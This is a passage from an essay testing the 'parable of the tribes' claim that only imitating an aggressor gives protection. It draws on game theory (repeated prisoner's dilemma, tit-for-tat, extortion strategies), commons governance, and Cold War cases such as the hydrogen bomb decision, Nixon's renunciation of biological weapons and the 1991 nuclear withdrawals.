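The argument's fifth premise is that only imitation protects an actor from a strategic rival. In the parable of the tribes, Schmookler reaches this conclusion partly by counting successful self-defence as imitation, arguing that "power can be stopped only by power."

A defender can copy an aggressor's weapons without copying its aims. A tribe that learns to forge iron swords but uses them only to defend its own borders has not become a conqueror. If all its neighbours do the same, they may live in peace, though at greater expense than before. This is hardly a problem for Schmookler's theory of why societies everywhere came to organise themselves for power, since a peaceful tribe with a king, heavy taxes and a standing army fits it well. But the claim that a ruthless rival forces others to act ruthlessly holds only if the aggressor's conduct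 spreads along with its weapons.

Jack Miles, the original editor of *The Parable of the Tribes*, discussed Japan in a later exchange with Schmookler. Western industrial power compelled Japan to industrialise in self-defence, and Japan then built an empire in East Asia. Self-defence explains Japan's industrialisation better than it explains the empire, which, according to a Japanese memoir Miles had read, Japan saw as no more than its own version of a Western colonial empire.

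### The debate over the parable

*Debate in the Earth First! Journal about 'The Parable of the Tribes'* (1985) is a long exchange on this point that ran for about two years in a radical environmentalist magazine. Christoph Manes, an anarchist, accepted that once one community centralises its power, the others seem to have to do the same, perish or flee. But he imagined small communities, with laws and no rulers, that remember where centralisation led. When a neighbour starts to centralise, they join forces to stop it, by bloodshed if necessary. They fight "without imitating their enemy" because they know that imitation would destroy what they are defending.

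Manes's historical examples are weak. He says Iceland's Vikings held off feudal Europe for five centuries without a king or a standing army. The Icelandic commonwealth lasted a little over three centuries, from about 930 until the 1260s, and the ocean helped protect it. His other example is the American Indians, who lost to an enemy that he admits was too strong militarily for them to stop.

Schmookler replied that Manes was proposing collective security, in which every member promises to help any other that comes under attack. Members keep their independence, but voluntary help may never arrive. Schmookler cites Machiavelli's remark that distant powers ignore a war until it reaches them. He also cites Mussolini's invasion of Abyssinia. The members of the League of Nations responded with limited economic sanctions, which failed to stop Mussolini, though Schmookler says they did nothing.

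Suppose it takes six tribes to stop an aggressor, and eight have promised to come. If each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the rest, enough will come 96 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance, enough will come only 32 per cent of the time. A tribe that doubts the others may also stay home rather than join the losing side, so collective security is itself a stag hunt.

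Schmookler thinks that collective security, with a small international peacekeeping force, might be the best arrangement for the whole world, because nobody could escape a world government that became a tyranny. It would work only if the other members together were much stronger than even the strongest member. Within regions, he prefers a limited central government with checks on its power. In *Better Human Story # 5* (2017), he describes the goal as a world where societies can choose to be "weak but secure". These remedies would remove the argument's first premise, that nobody can enforce agreements, but they offer little to a tribe whose neighbour attacks before they are in place.

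### The prospect of meeting again

Rivals who expect to meet again can each threaten to stop cooperating if the other does. Carrying out the threat would count as following the rival, but if the threat works, neither player ever defects.

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let *w* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. One player threatens permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for ever. The other player can expect:

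- from always cooperating, 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*)
- from defecting, 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least one-half. A defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in each later round, and when *w* is one-half there is one later round on average.

This assumes that the victim notices a betrayal at once, can act quickly enough to respond in the next round, and has not lost the ability to respond. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time. A defector gets a payoff of 5 in every round until the victim responds.

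| Circumstances | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| The victim notices every betrayal and responds in the next round | 50% |
| The victim has a 50% chance of noticing each betrayal | 67% |
| The victim has a 10% chance of noticing each betrayal | 91% |
| The defector gets five rounds of gains before the victim can respond | 87% |
| The first betrayal has a 25% chance of leaving the victim unable to respond, ever | 67% |
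| The first betrayal has a more than 50% chance of doing so | No chance is high enough |

The last row describes Schmookler's tribes. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an attack that will probably leave nobody to retaliate, however long the neighbours expect to live beside each other.

Tit-for-tat is a weaker threat than permanent retaliation because the punishment ends once the other player cooperates again. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets payoffs of 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, which is better than steady cooperation unless the chance of another round is at least two-thirds.

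### Axelrod's tournaments

Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, recounts how the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The first tournament had 14 entries, and every game lasted 200 moves. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, the simplest program, had the highest average score.

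Axelrod then ran a second tournament with 63 programs. Each move had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to defect on the last move. The entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many tried to beat it. Tester defected immediately to test whether its opponent would retaliate, while Tranquillizer established mutual cooperation before trying to exploit its opponent. Only Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, and it won again.

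Yet tit-for-tat did not beat a single opponent, either when it won or when it was the favourite. It defects only after the opponent has defected, so it can never get the payoff of 5 more often than the opponent does, and can at best draw.

Tit-for-tat can win a tournament without outscoring any opponent in a single match. Consider a tournament with two tit-for-tat players and three players who always defect, in which each pair plays 200 rounds. A defector beats a tit-for-tat player by 204 to 199 because the tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round. Two defectors draw with 200 each, and the two tit-for-tat players draw with 600 each. Each tit-for-tat player finishes with 1,197 points and each defector with 808.

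*Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) points out that the result depended on which programs took part. A more lenient program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

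Mistakes are also a problem for tit-for-tat. If one of two players using it defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 per round instead of 3, and another accident can leave them both defecting. A generous version forgives some defections, and with these payoffs and a long relationship, it can safely forgive up to one in three. A player who defects once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round unless the other player forgives, so retaliation must be at least two-thirds likely for the average loss to cancel the gain.

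### Extortion

Tit-for-tat can't come out ahead of its opponent, but *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) surprised many theorists by showing that some strategies always do. A player using one of these strategies, called an extortioner, cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, and keeps most of the benefit.

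With the usual payoffs, one such strategy works like this. If both players cooperated in the last round, the extortioner cooperates with a probability of 7/9. If only the other player cooperated, the probability is 2/3. If the other player defected, the extortioner always defects. The long-run averages are:

| Other player | Extortioner's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
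| Cooperates half the time, at random | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| Always cooperates | 3.5 | 2.25 |

Whatever the other player does, the extortioner's score exceeds the mutual defection payoff of 1 by twice as much as the other player's does. The other player still does best by always cooperating. Press and Dyson conclude that an opponent who simply adapts to get a higher score will give in.

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each would have to gain twice as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied populations where successful strategies spread. Extortion did very well in head-to-head games, but in large populations it was replaced by generous strategies that cooperate and forgive. The same researchers later found that selfish strategies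 can be more successful when the available payoffs also vary, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Biologists Find Evolution Favors Strategic Cooperation and Selfishness*.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched participants with a computer program that played either extortionately or generously. The extortionate programs outscored every human they faced but earned less than the generous ones, because people withheld some cooperation. Withholding it cost the participants money, but it cost the extortioners more. In the table above, a player who switches from full cooperation to constant defection loses 1.25 a round, while the extortioner loses 2.5.

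This resistance has limits. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) found conditions where extortion earned more than generosity. Participants who knew they were playing a computer program cooperated as much with an extortioner as with a generous opponent. Resistance also works less well when being ahead is itself rewarded, as the title of *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* indicates.

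### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues sort many of the best-known strategies into two groups. A *partner* never defects first and responds to defection so that the other player does best by always cooperating. A *rival* makes sure it never gets less than the other player. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner when the relationship is likely to last, while constant defection and extortion are rivals.

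A partner must accept sometimes getting less than an exploiter. But the exploiter still gets less than they would have by cooperating, so they have no reason to continue unless they care about being ahead. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) shows that partners who remember only a fixed number of rounds can sustain cooperation even against someone who remembers more.

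If the expected number of rounds is finite, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner can't be the first to defect and a rival can't be the first to cooperate. If all players are rivals, they all defect. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, found strategies that are both, but in a setting where the opening rounds don't affect the long-run average payoff.

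In simulations, partners spread when populations are large, cooperation is very beneficial and mistakes are rare. Rivals do better when populations are small or relationships are short. In the earlier tournament, which had five players, tit-for-tat finished well ahead. If only one tit-for-tat player and one defector had taken part, the defector would have won by 204 to 199, and anyone copying the winner would have learned to defect. Results from large populations may therefore not apply to two superpowers or a handful of firms.

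### Punishment and shared rules

In groups larger than two, members can punish the defector without punishing anyone else, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested the effect of punishment on real groups of four in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000). When the same people stayed together for ten rounds and could pay to reduce one another's earnings, about four in five gave everything they had in the final round. Without punishment, about half of the same people gave nothing in the final round.

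*Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002) tested whether people punish others only to improve their own later rounds. None of the 240 students met the same person twice, so punishing someone could not benefit the punisher later. A student could spend 1 unit of money to take 3 from someone else, and 84 per cent did so at least once. In about three-quarters of cases, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less.

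In the experiment, each unit spent on punishment took three from the target, whereas a state that attacks an equally armed neighbour may lose as much as it inflicts. People also have to punish the right target. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment in 16 cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, participants often punished those who had given the most, and punishment raised cooperation much less than in the other cities.

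Some communities have enforced limits on shared resources for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed villagers to graze only as many cows on the common pasture in summer as they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who broke the rule and keep half the fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

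Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements tended to share eight features:

- clear limits on who may use the resource
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they bind
- monitors who are users themselves or answer to them
- penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside governments that respect the community's right to organise
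- for larger systems, several layers of organisation

Small initial penalties, unlike permanent retaliation, allow for mistakes. They work because most users are willing to follow a rule if they can see that others do. The users Ostrom studied also lived near one another, expected their children to stay, and could count their neighbours' cows. Rivals who develop weapons in secret cannot check on each other in this way. Most of the communities Ostrom studied also did not have to deal with a member who could conquer the rest.

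### Shutting defectors out

Instead of copying a defector, a group may also be able to exclude them from the benefits of cooperation. When nine of the ten villagers in the earlier example paid into the common pot and shared it with the tenth, the free rider ended up with 37 coins and everyone else with 27. If they exclude the free rider, the nine share 270 coins and have 30 each, while the free rider keeps 10, so contributing is clearly the better choice.

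In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let groups vote to expel members. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of what people had.

Exclusion fails if the benefit reaches everyone anyway, as clean air does, if the excluded party can take it by force, or if some members keep dealing with the defector for their own profit. Those who control membership may also abuse that power. In an experiment that Hilbe and colleagues describe, one randomly chosen participant could replace a partner every ten rounds, and the replaced partner then had no way to earn money for a while. Participants with this power learned to make their partners cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

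### Making the first move

None of this tells rivals who already distrust each other how to start cooperating. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It differs from a treaty because one side begins without waiting for an agreement:

1. It announces a small concession in advance, explains that the purpose is to reduce tension, and invites the other side to respond.
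2. It carries out the concession on schedule, in a way the other side can check, even if no promise of a response has come.
3. It continues with further small steps for some time, and makes larger ones only if the other side reciprocates.
4. It keeps enough nuclear and conventional forces throughout to retaliate, and resists any attempt to exploit the concessions.

Suppose the rival is a stag hunter who needs to be two-thirds sure that the other side is peaceful before cooperating, and is now only 40 per cent sure. If there is a 90 per cent chance that a peaceful state would make a concession and a 30 per cent chance that an aggressor would fake one, a single concession raises the rival's confidence to 67 per cent, and a second raises it to 86 per cent. But if the chance that an aggressor would fake each concession is 80 per cent, it takes ten concessions to reach two-thirds. Scrapping only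 obsolete weapons therefore builds little trust, because an aggressor could easily do the same.

The method works only if the rival's hostility comes mainly from fear. A rival that prefers to defect while the other side cooperates will accept each concession and wait for the next. Osgood limits the damage by keeping the early steps small, but this helps only if the initiator can stop in time and no single step gives the rival a decisive advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar with some of their nuclear weapons in 1991.

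### Defence that does not threaten

A threatened state can also make attack unprofitable without gaining the ability to attack others. Suppose an aggressor would gain 10 from conquest, lose 4 by attacking whether or not it succeeded, and have an 80 per cent chance of success. The attack is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If fortifications or mobile defenders reduce the chance of success to 30 per cent, the attack is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and the aggressor does better by not attacking. As Jervis argued, this requires defence to be affordable and to look different from preparation for an attack. Such defences don't help a state that needs to protect distant allies or shipping, or a firm that is losing customers to a rival.

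Resistance can instead make conquest less valuable. If the people of an occupied country refuse to work, pay taxes or obey, its value in this example might fall from 10 to 4. Even with an 80 per cent chance of success, the attack would then be worth 0.8 × 4 − 4 = −0.8.

In *Tribal Conflict* (1984), an exchange of letters about Schmookler's book, the reviewer Brian Thomas cited Gandhi's campaign against British rule in India to refute the parable. Schmookler replied that Gandhi faced perhaps the most humane of the empires, at a time when two world wars had weakened the colonial powers. He asked how many Gandhis had vanished unnoticed into the Soviet Gulag. Thomas answered that a counterexample doesn't have to apply everywhere.

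Thomas is right if the premise is that nothing except imitation *ever* works, but Schmookler's reply still matters to anyone deciding what to do about a particular aggressor. Britain needed Indians to run India, so the country became less valuable to Britain when they refused to cooperate. Both men doubted that the same method could have saved Native Americans, because the settlers wanted their land and had little need for their labour.

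## When states followed an armed rival and when they did not

In four cases from the 20th century, the United States responded to an armed rival in different ways. It raced Germany for the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union for the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 it gave up biological weapons on its own, and in 1991 it withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. American leaders often had a poor idea of what the rival was doing.

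### Racing a German bomb that nobody was building

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, grew out of fear of a German one. In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew as much as he did.

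He was right about what the Germans knew, but they drew a different conclusion. That same month, the physicist Werner Heisenberg shared his doubts with Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Speer came away believing that a bomb would take years even with the strongest possible support. The Germans thought they could hardly spare the effort and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. They continued with a small research programme, which involved about 1,000 people according to an estimate the historian David Holloway cited in a 2018 interview with the same museum. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 at its peak.

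The Americans' fear of a German bomb was mistaken, but acting on it may still have been reasonable. Suppose a bomb project costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if Germany also built a bomb. The project is worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb is above 2 per cent, so evidence that lowers the chance from 50 to 5 per cent doesn't change the decision.

General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, reasoned in much this way. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German atomic attack seemed unlikely, but that he couldn't rely on this while any real doubt remained. An Allied mission found in November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. According to Wellerstein, Groves was not entirely convinced until spring 1945.

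By then the Americans had other reasons to finish the bomb, including the war with Japan. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race with Germany.

Germany's decision in 1942 to hold back from building an atomic bomb did it no harm, but only because it surrendered three months before the Americans bombed Hiroshima. If the war in Europe had lasted until the autumn, Germany might have been a target too, and the decision would look like a terrible mistake.

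The Soviet Union did follow. Stalin had approved a small project in September 1942, after receiving intelligence reports, some of them on German work. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were involved in some way, many of them mining uranium. The Americans had been trying to beat Germany, which was not racing to build a bomb, but their success gave Stalin a real rival to catch up with. Holloway adds that physicists in several countries were already interested in a bomb, so American restraint might only have delayed the others.

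### The case against the hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, though nobody yet knew how to build one. It would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion, and its power had no obvious limit.

The US Atomic Energy Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer. In October 1949, none of the eight members present supported an all-out effort. Six of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, for these reasons:

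- The Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. Using it would mean slaughtering civilians, and it "might become a weapon of genocide".
- The Russians might well build one too, but American work on it would not deter them.
- If they ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
- By holding back, the United States could set an example and give people some hope of limiting total war.

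The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They argued that other countries could probably detect a test even without inspectors.

The committee thought a determined effort to build the bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years. In the same report, it recommended making atomic weapons available for the battlefield and looking urgently at how to produce more material for bombs, so it did not want to disarm.

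The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not to. They also said that American restraint would not stop others from building it. Oppenheimer's majority largely agreed on this point, since it did not claim that the Russians would surely hold back. The main disagreement was over what would happen if the United States cooperated and the Soviet Union defected, which the Chiefs considered unbearable but the committee considered safe enough because of the existing bombs.

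In January 1950, President Harry Truman sided with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted the United States to develop a hydrogen bomb. At a seven-minute meeting, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one. When they nodded, he said the United States had no choice.

### Did the United States miss a chance?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to work out what restraint would have cost. York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, imagines that the United States held back in 1950 and the Soviet Union did not. In August 1953, as really happened, the Soviet Union tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion. The United States detects this and starts a crash programme of its own. York considers two ways the race might then have gone:

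| | First American test of a multimegaton bomb | First Soviet test of a multimegaton bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **What happened** | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| **York's most likely alternative** | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| **York's worst plausible alternative** | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have been only about five months ahead. York argued that this would hardly have mattered, because building a large number of usable weapons after a first test takes years, and the Americans could produce them faster. The Americans would also have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. He thought the risk was small, and that restraint might have delayed the hydrogen bomb until both countries had leaders more interested in arms control. He put the chance of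 a lasting benefit at well below even, but thought the chance was worth taking.

McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, found this argument technically but not politically persuasive. Writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, he argued that no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after choosing to stay out of the race. He thought Truman was right to build the bomb if the alternative was to renounce it alone.

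Bundy complains that nobody offered Truman a third choice. The United States could have proposed a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, which is close to what Fermi and Rabi had in mind. No country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and other countries could detect a large test from outside its borders. Both sides could have continued their theoretical work, and neither would have had to admit inspectors, whom Stalin would never have accepted.

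Under Bundy's ban, the United States would have noticed a violation and still had time to respond, two conditions that make a threat of retaliation work. But it would have been hard to decide which tests to ban. The Americans were already planning to test "boosted" atomic bombs, which use a little fusion to make the fission more efficient, and the General Advisory Committee strongly supported that work. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only about a fifth of its energy from fusion. A ban would have needed a limit between the two, and both sides would have had a reason to test closer and closer to it.

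Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have agreed to the ban, only that someone should have asked.

### What the Soviet records show

York and Bundy wrote before Russia opened many of its archives. York thought the two countries had started their programmes at about the same time, and Bundy thought the Soviet decision might even have come first. Holloway describes a different order of events. Soviet scientists reported in 1946 that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, and two groups began studying designs in 1948. The scientists recommended going ahead in the summer of 1949, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, did nothing because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test.

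After Truman announced his decision, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees on a hydrogen bomb, and Stalin signed them within about a month. Beria told Stalin that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but the Soviet Union needed one because the Americans were going to have one. Holloway sums up the Soviet attitude as "They have this, we must have this."

This is good evidence that Truman's announcement set the timing, but weaker evidence that Stalin would have held back without it. His scientists already wanted to go ahead, and Beria would have had more time for them once the atomic bomb worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed on either way. When Holloway began his research, he favoured an earlier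 proposal by the physicist Niels Bohr to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb and treat it as a common danger, but he ended up doubting that Stalin would have seen it that way.

The alternative York thought most likely also looks less likely now. He assumed that Soviet scientists would have needed years longer without the American test in 1952. But they weren't even sure that this test had involved fusion, although the larger American tests of 1954 do seem to have spurred them on.

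York also underrated the Soviet bomb of 1953. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, argue that it was a usable weapon and probably helped its designers find the much better design of 1955. By August 1955, the Soviet designers had an enlarged version of the 1953 bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons, more than three times that of the biggest American atomic bomb. They abandoned it only because the better design made it obsolete. So the Soviet Union could probably have had a megaton weapon by 1955 without discovering the modern hydrogen bomb.

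York's worst case was the one that mattered for American security. The enlarged bomb used so much scarce material that the Soviet Union built only a handful. American restraint would have been embarrassing and frightening but not fatal if York is right about how quickly the United States could have caught up.

### Giving up biological weapons

Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s, according to *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009). In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its stockpile and do only defensive research. He asked for nothing in return. In 1972, the two countries signed a treaty banning the weapons, but it had no inspection system.

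The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the leak until 1992.

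The United States was a lone cooperator for about two decades, and it came to no obvious harm. For most of that time it had no reason to follow, because it didn't know how large the Soviet programme was. But in 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments then pressed Soviet leaders to shut it down, and the United States still did not restart its own.

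Nuclear weapons explain much of this restraint. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. A stock of anthrax would have added little to that threat. The United States did no worse by holding back than by following, so the argument's third premise was false.

Holding back may have been the better choice for the United States even on self-interest alone. A review in Issues in Science and Technology finds it plausible that American planners feared biological weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap way for weaker countries to offset the American nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. By giving them up, Nixon could suggest to those countries that such weapons weren't worth having.

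Nuclear deterrence can't fully explain the outcome, though, because it works against an attacker the victim can identify, and a disease outbreak can look natural. The case shows that the United States could live beside a cheating rival for 20 years of peace. But the superpowers never fought each other, so nobody found out how much harm the Soviet weapons would have done in a war.

It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union was simply taking advantage. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme more carefully. If Soviet leaders thought the same, they were following a rival that had already stopped, much as the Americans had raced against a German bomb that did not exist. But a government seeking an advantage would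 have behaved the same way, and would have had good reason to tell its scientists that the Americans were cheating.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most places it kept them, including the ground forces in Europe and all surface ships. He also took bombers off alert, and by the end of the next day none were on alert, for the first time in more than 30 years. Bush challenged the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for an answer. According to Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992*, only the proposals for talks and a formal treaty depended on Soviet agreement.

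Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded eight days later with comparable cuts. Bush announced further steps on 28 January 1992, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, followed the next day. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, which Koch describes as the largest reduction the country had ever made in so short a time.

The sequence resembles Osgood's plan for reducing tension by going first, except that Bush began with a large step. This carried little risk because the short-range weapons in Europe were mainly meant to stop an invasion by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which had dissolved that July. The United States also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. After a failed coup in Moscow in August, American officials were more worried that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons than that it would use them. Bush wanted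 Gorbachev to follow so that Soviet warheads would return to safe storage, which Gorbachev also wanted.

Neither side could check whether the other kept its word, and American officials have since accused Russia of not carrying out all its promises. Independent estimates give Russia well over 1,000 short-range warheads today, against a few hundred for the United States. Mutual restraint held best while neither side thought the weapons mattered much, and for many years the United States did little about this gap. But in 2018 the Defense Department proposed a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, partly in response to it.

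### Do rivals' arms really rise together?

Four cases chosen because they differ can't show what usually happens, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many rivalries. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, made the first serious attempt. In his model, published in full in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), each side's arms grow faster the more its rival has and more slowly the more it already has itself:

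rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *x* is one side's arms and *y* is the other's. *k* measures how strongly a side reacts to its rival, *a* measures how much the expense holds it back, and *g* is lasting grievances. The other side follows the same rule with *x* and *y* swapped. If both sides have the same *k* and *a*, arms settle at a steady level when *a* is larger than *k*. When *k* is larger and there are grievances, arms keep growing.

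Richardson tested this on the years before the First World War, adding together the military spending of France and Russia on one side and of Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other:

| Year | Combined spending (millions of pounds) | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

The model predicts that the annual increases rise in a straight line with total spending, and they do, almost perfectly. Each extra £1 million of combined spending went with an annual increase about £0.7 million larger. But there are only four increases, and many other accelerating processes would fit them about as well. The combined figures also can't show whether either side was reacting to the other, since both might have been arming for their own reasons.

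Later studies of particular pairs have had mixed results. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), the economists Paul Dunne and Ron Smith found more evidence of mutual reaction between India and Pakistan than between Greece and Turkey. One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Budgets can rise together because of inflation or economic growth, and the Soviet Union kept its true military spending secret. Weapon counts show a different pattern from budgets. The United States had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960, and Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many. The American total peaked in the late 1960s and then fell, while the Soviet total kept rising for nearly 20 more years, until the mid-1980s.

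The Soviet leaders still followed, but after a long delay. They decided to match the Americans after backing down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Holloway says they were motivated less by military targets than by status, because they thought the Americans would not treat them as equals until the two countries had similar numbers of weapons. A study that compared the two countries' weapons year by year could miss the delayed response.

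### Do arms races lead to war?

The political scientist Michael Wallace reported a striking answer in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979). He examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965 and asked whether the two countries had been in an arms race beforehand:

| | Dispute became a war | Dispute did not become a war |
|---|---|---|
| **Arms race beforehand** | 23 | 5 |
| **No arms race beforehand** | 3 | 68 |

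In Wallace's data, war followed 82 per cent of the disputes that came after an arms race and 4 per cent of the rest. Critics soon pointed out that he had counted each pair of countries in a large war separately, so many of his 23 wars were parts of the two world wars. They also objected that he measured an arms race by multiplying the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, so a very rapid build-up by one could count as a race even if the other had barely changed.

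Paul Diehl corrected for both in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983). He merged the disputes that belonged together and counted a mutual build-up only if both countries had raised military spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years. The pattern almost vanished. Only 12 disputes followed a mutual build-up, and three of those became wars. Ten of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

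Susan Sample compared the two approaches in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) and reached a conclusion between them. She found that disputes were more likely to become wars after both sides had armed, but that this link was much weaker in the nuclear age. All these studies start with disputes, however, so they may miss cases where arming deterred a rival and no dispute occurred. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005), Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison therefore also followed rivals through years without disputes, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

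It is harder to show that the arms races caused the wars. Suppose a fifth of rivalries are tense. Tense rivals have an 80 per cent chance of racing and a 40 per cent chance of going to war, while for calm rivals the chances are 10 and 2 per cent. Suppose also that racing itself has no effect on war. War would still occur in about 27 per cent of rivalries with an arms race and only 4 per cent of those without one, because most of the rivals who race are the tense ones. Researchers try to allow for this, but tension is difficult to measure. The evidence gives reason to doubt that arming together usually keeps the peace, but it is too weak to establish how many wars restraint would have prevented.

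### When a lead looks decisive

The argument's fourth premise is that the loss from restraint is too great to bear. The case for following a rival was strongest in the two instances where leaders thought that getting a weapon first could decide a war. American leaders did not believe this about the weapons they gave up in 1969 and 1991.

The hydrogen bomb is the hardest case to judge, because well-informed people disagreed about whether atomic bombs alone were enough. The Joint Chiefs had some reason to think they were not. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes an American military study of May 1949 which found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. A later Russian study, which Holloway mentions in an interview, reached a similar conclusion about the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs the Americans had in 1953. By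 1957, the Americans had about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert.

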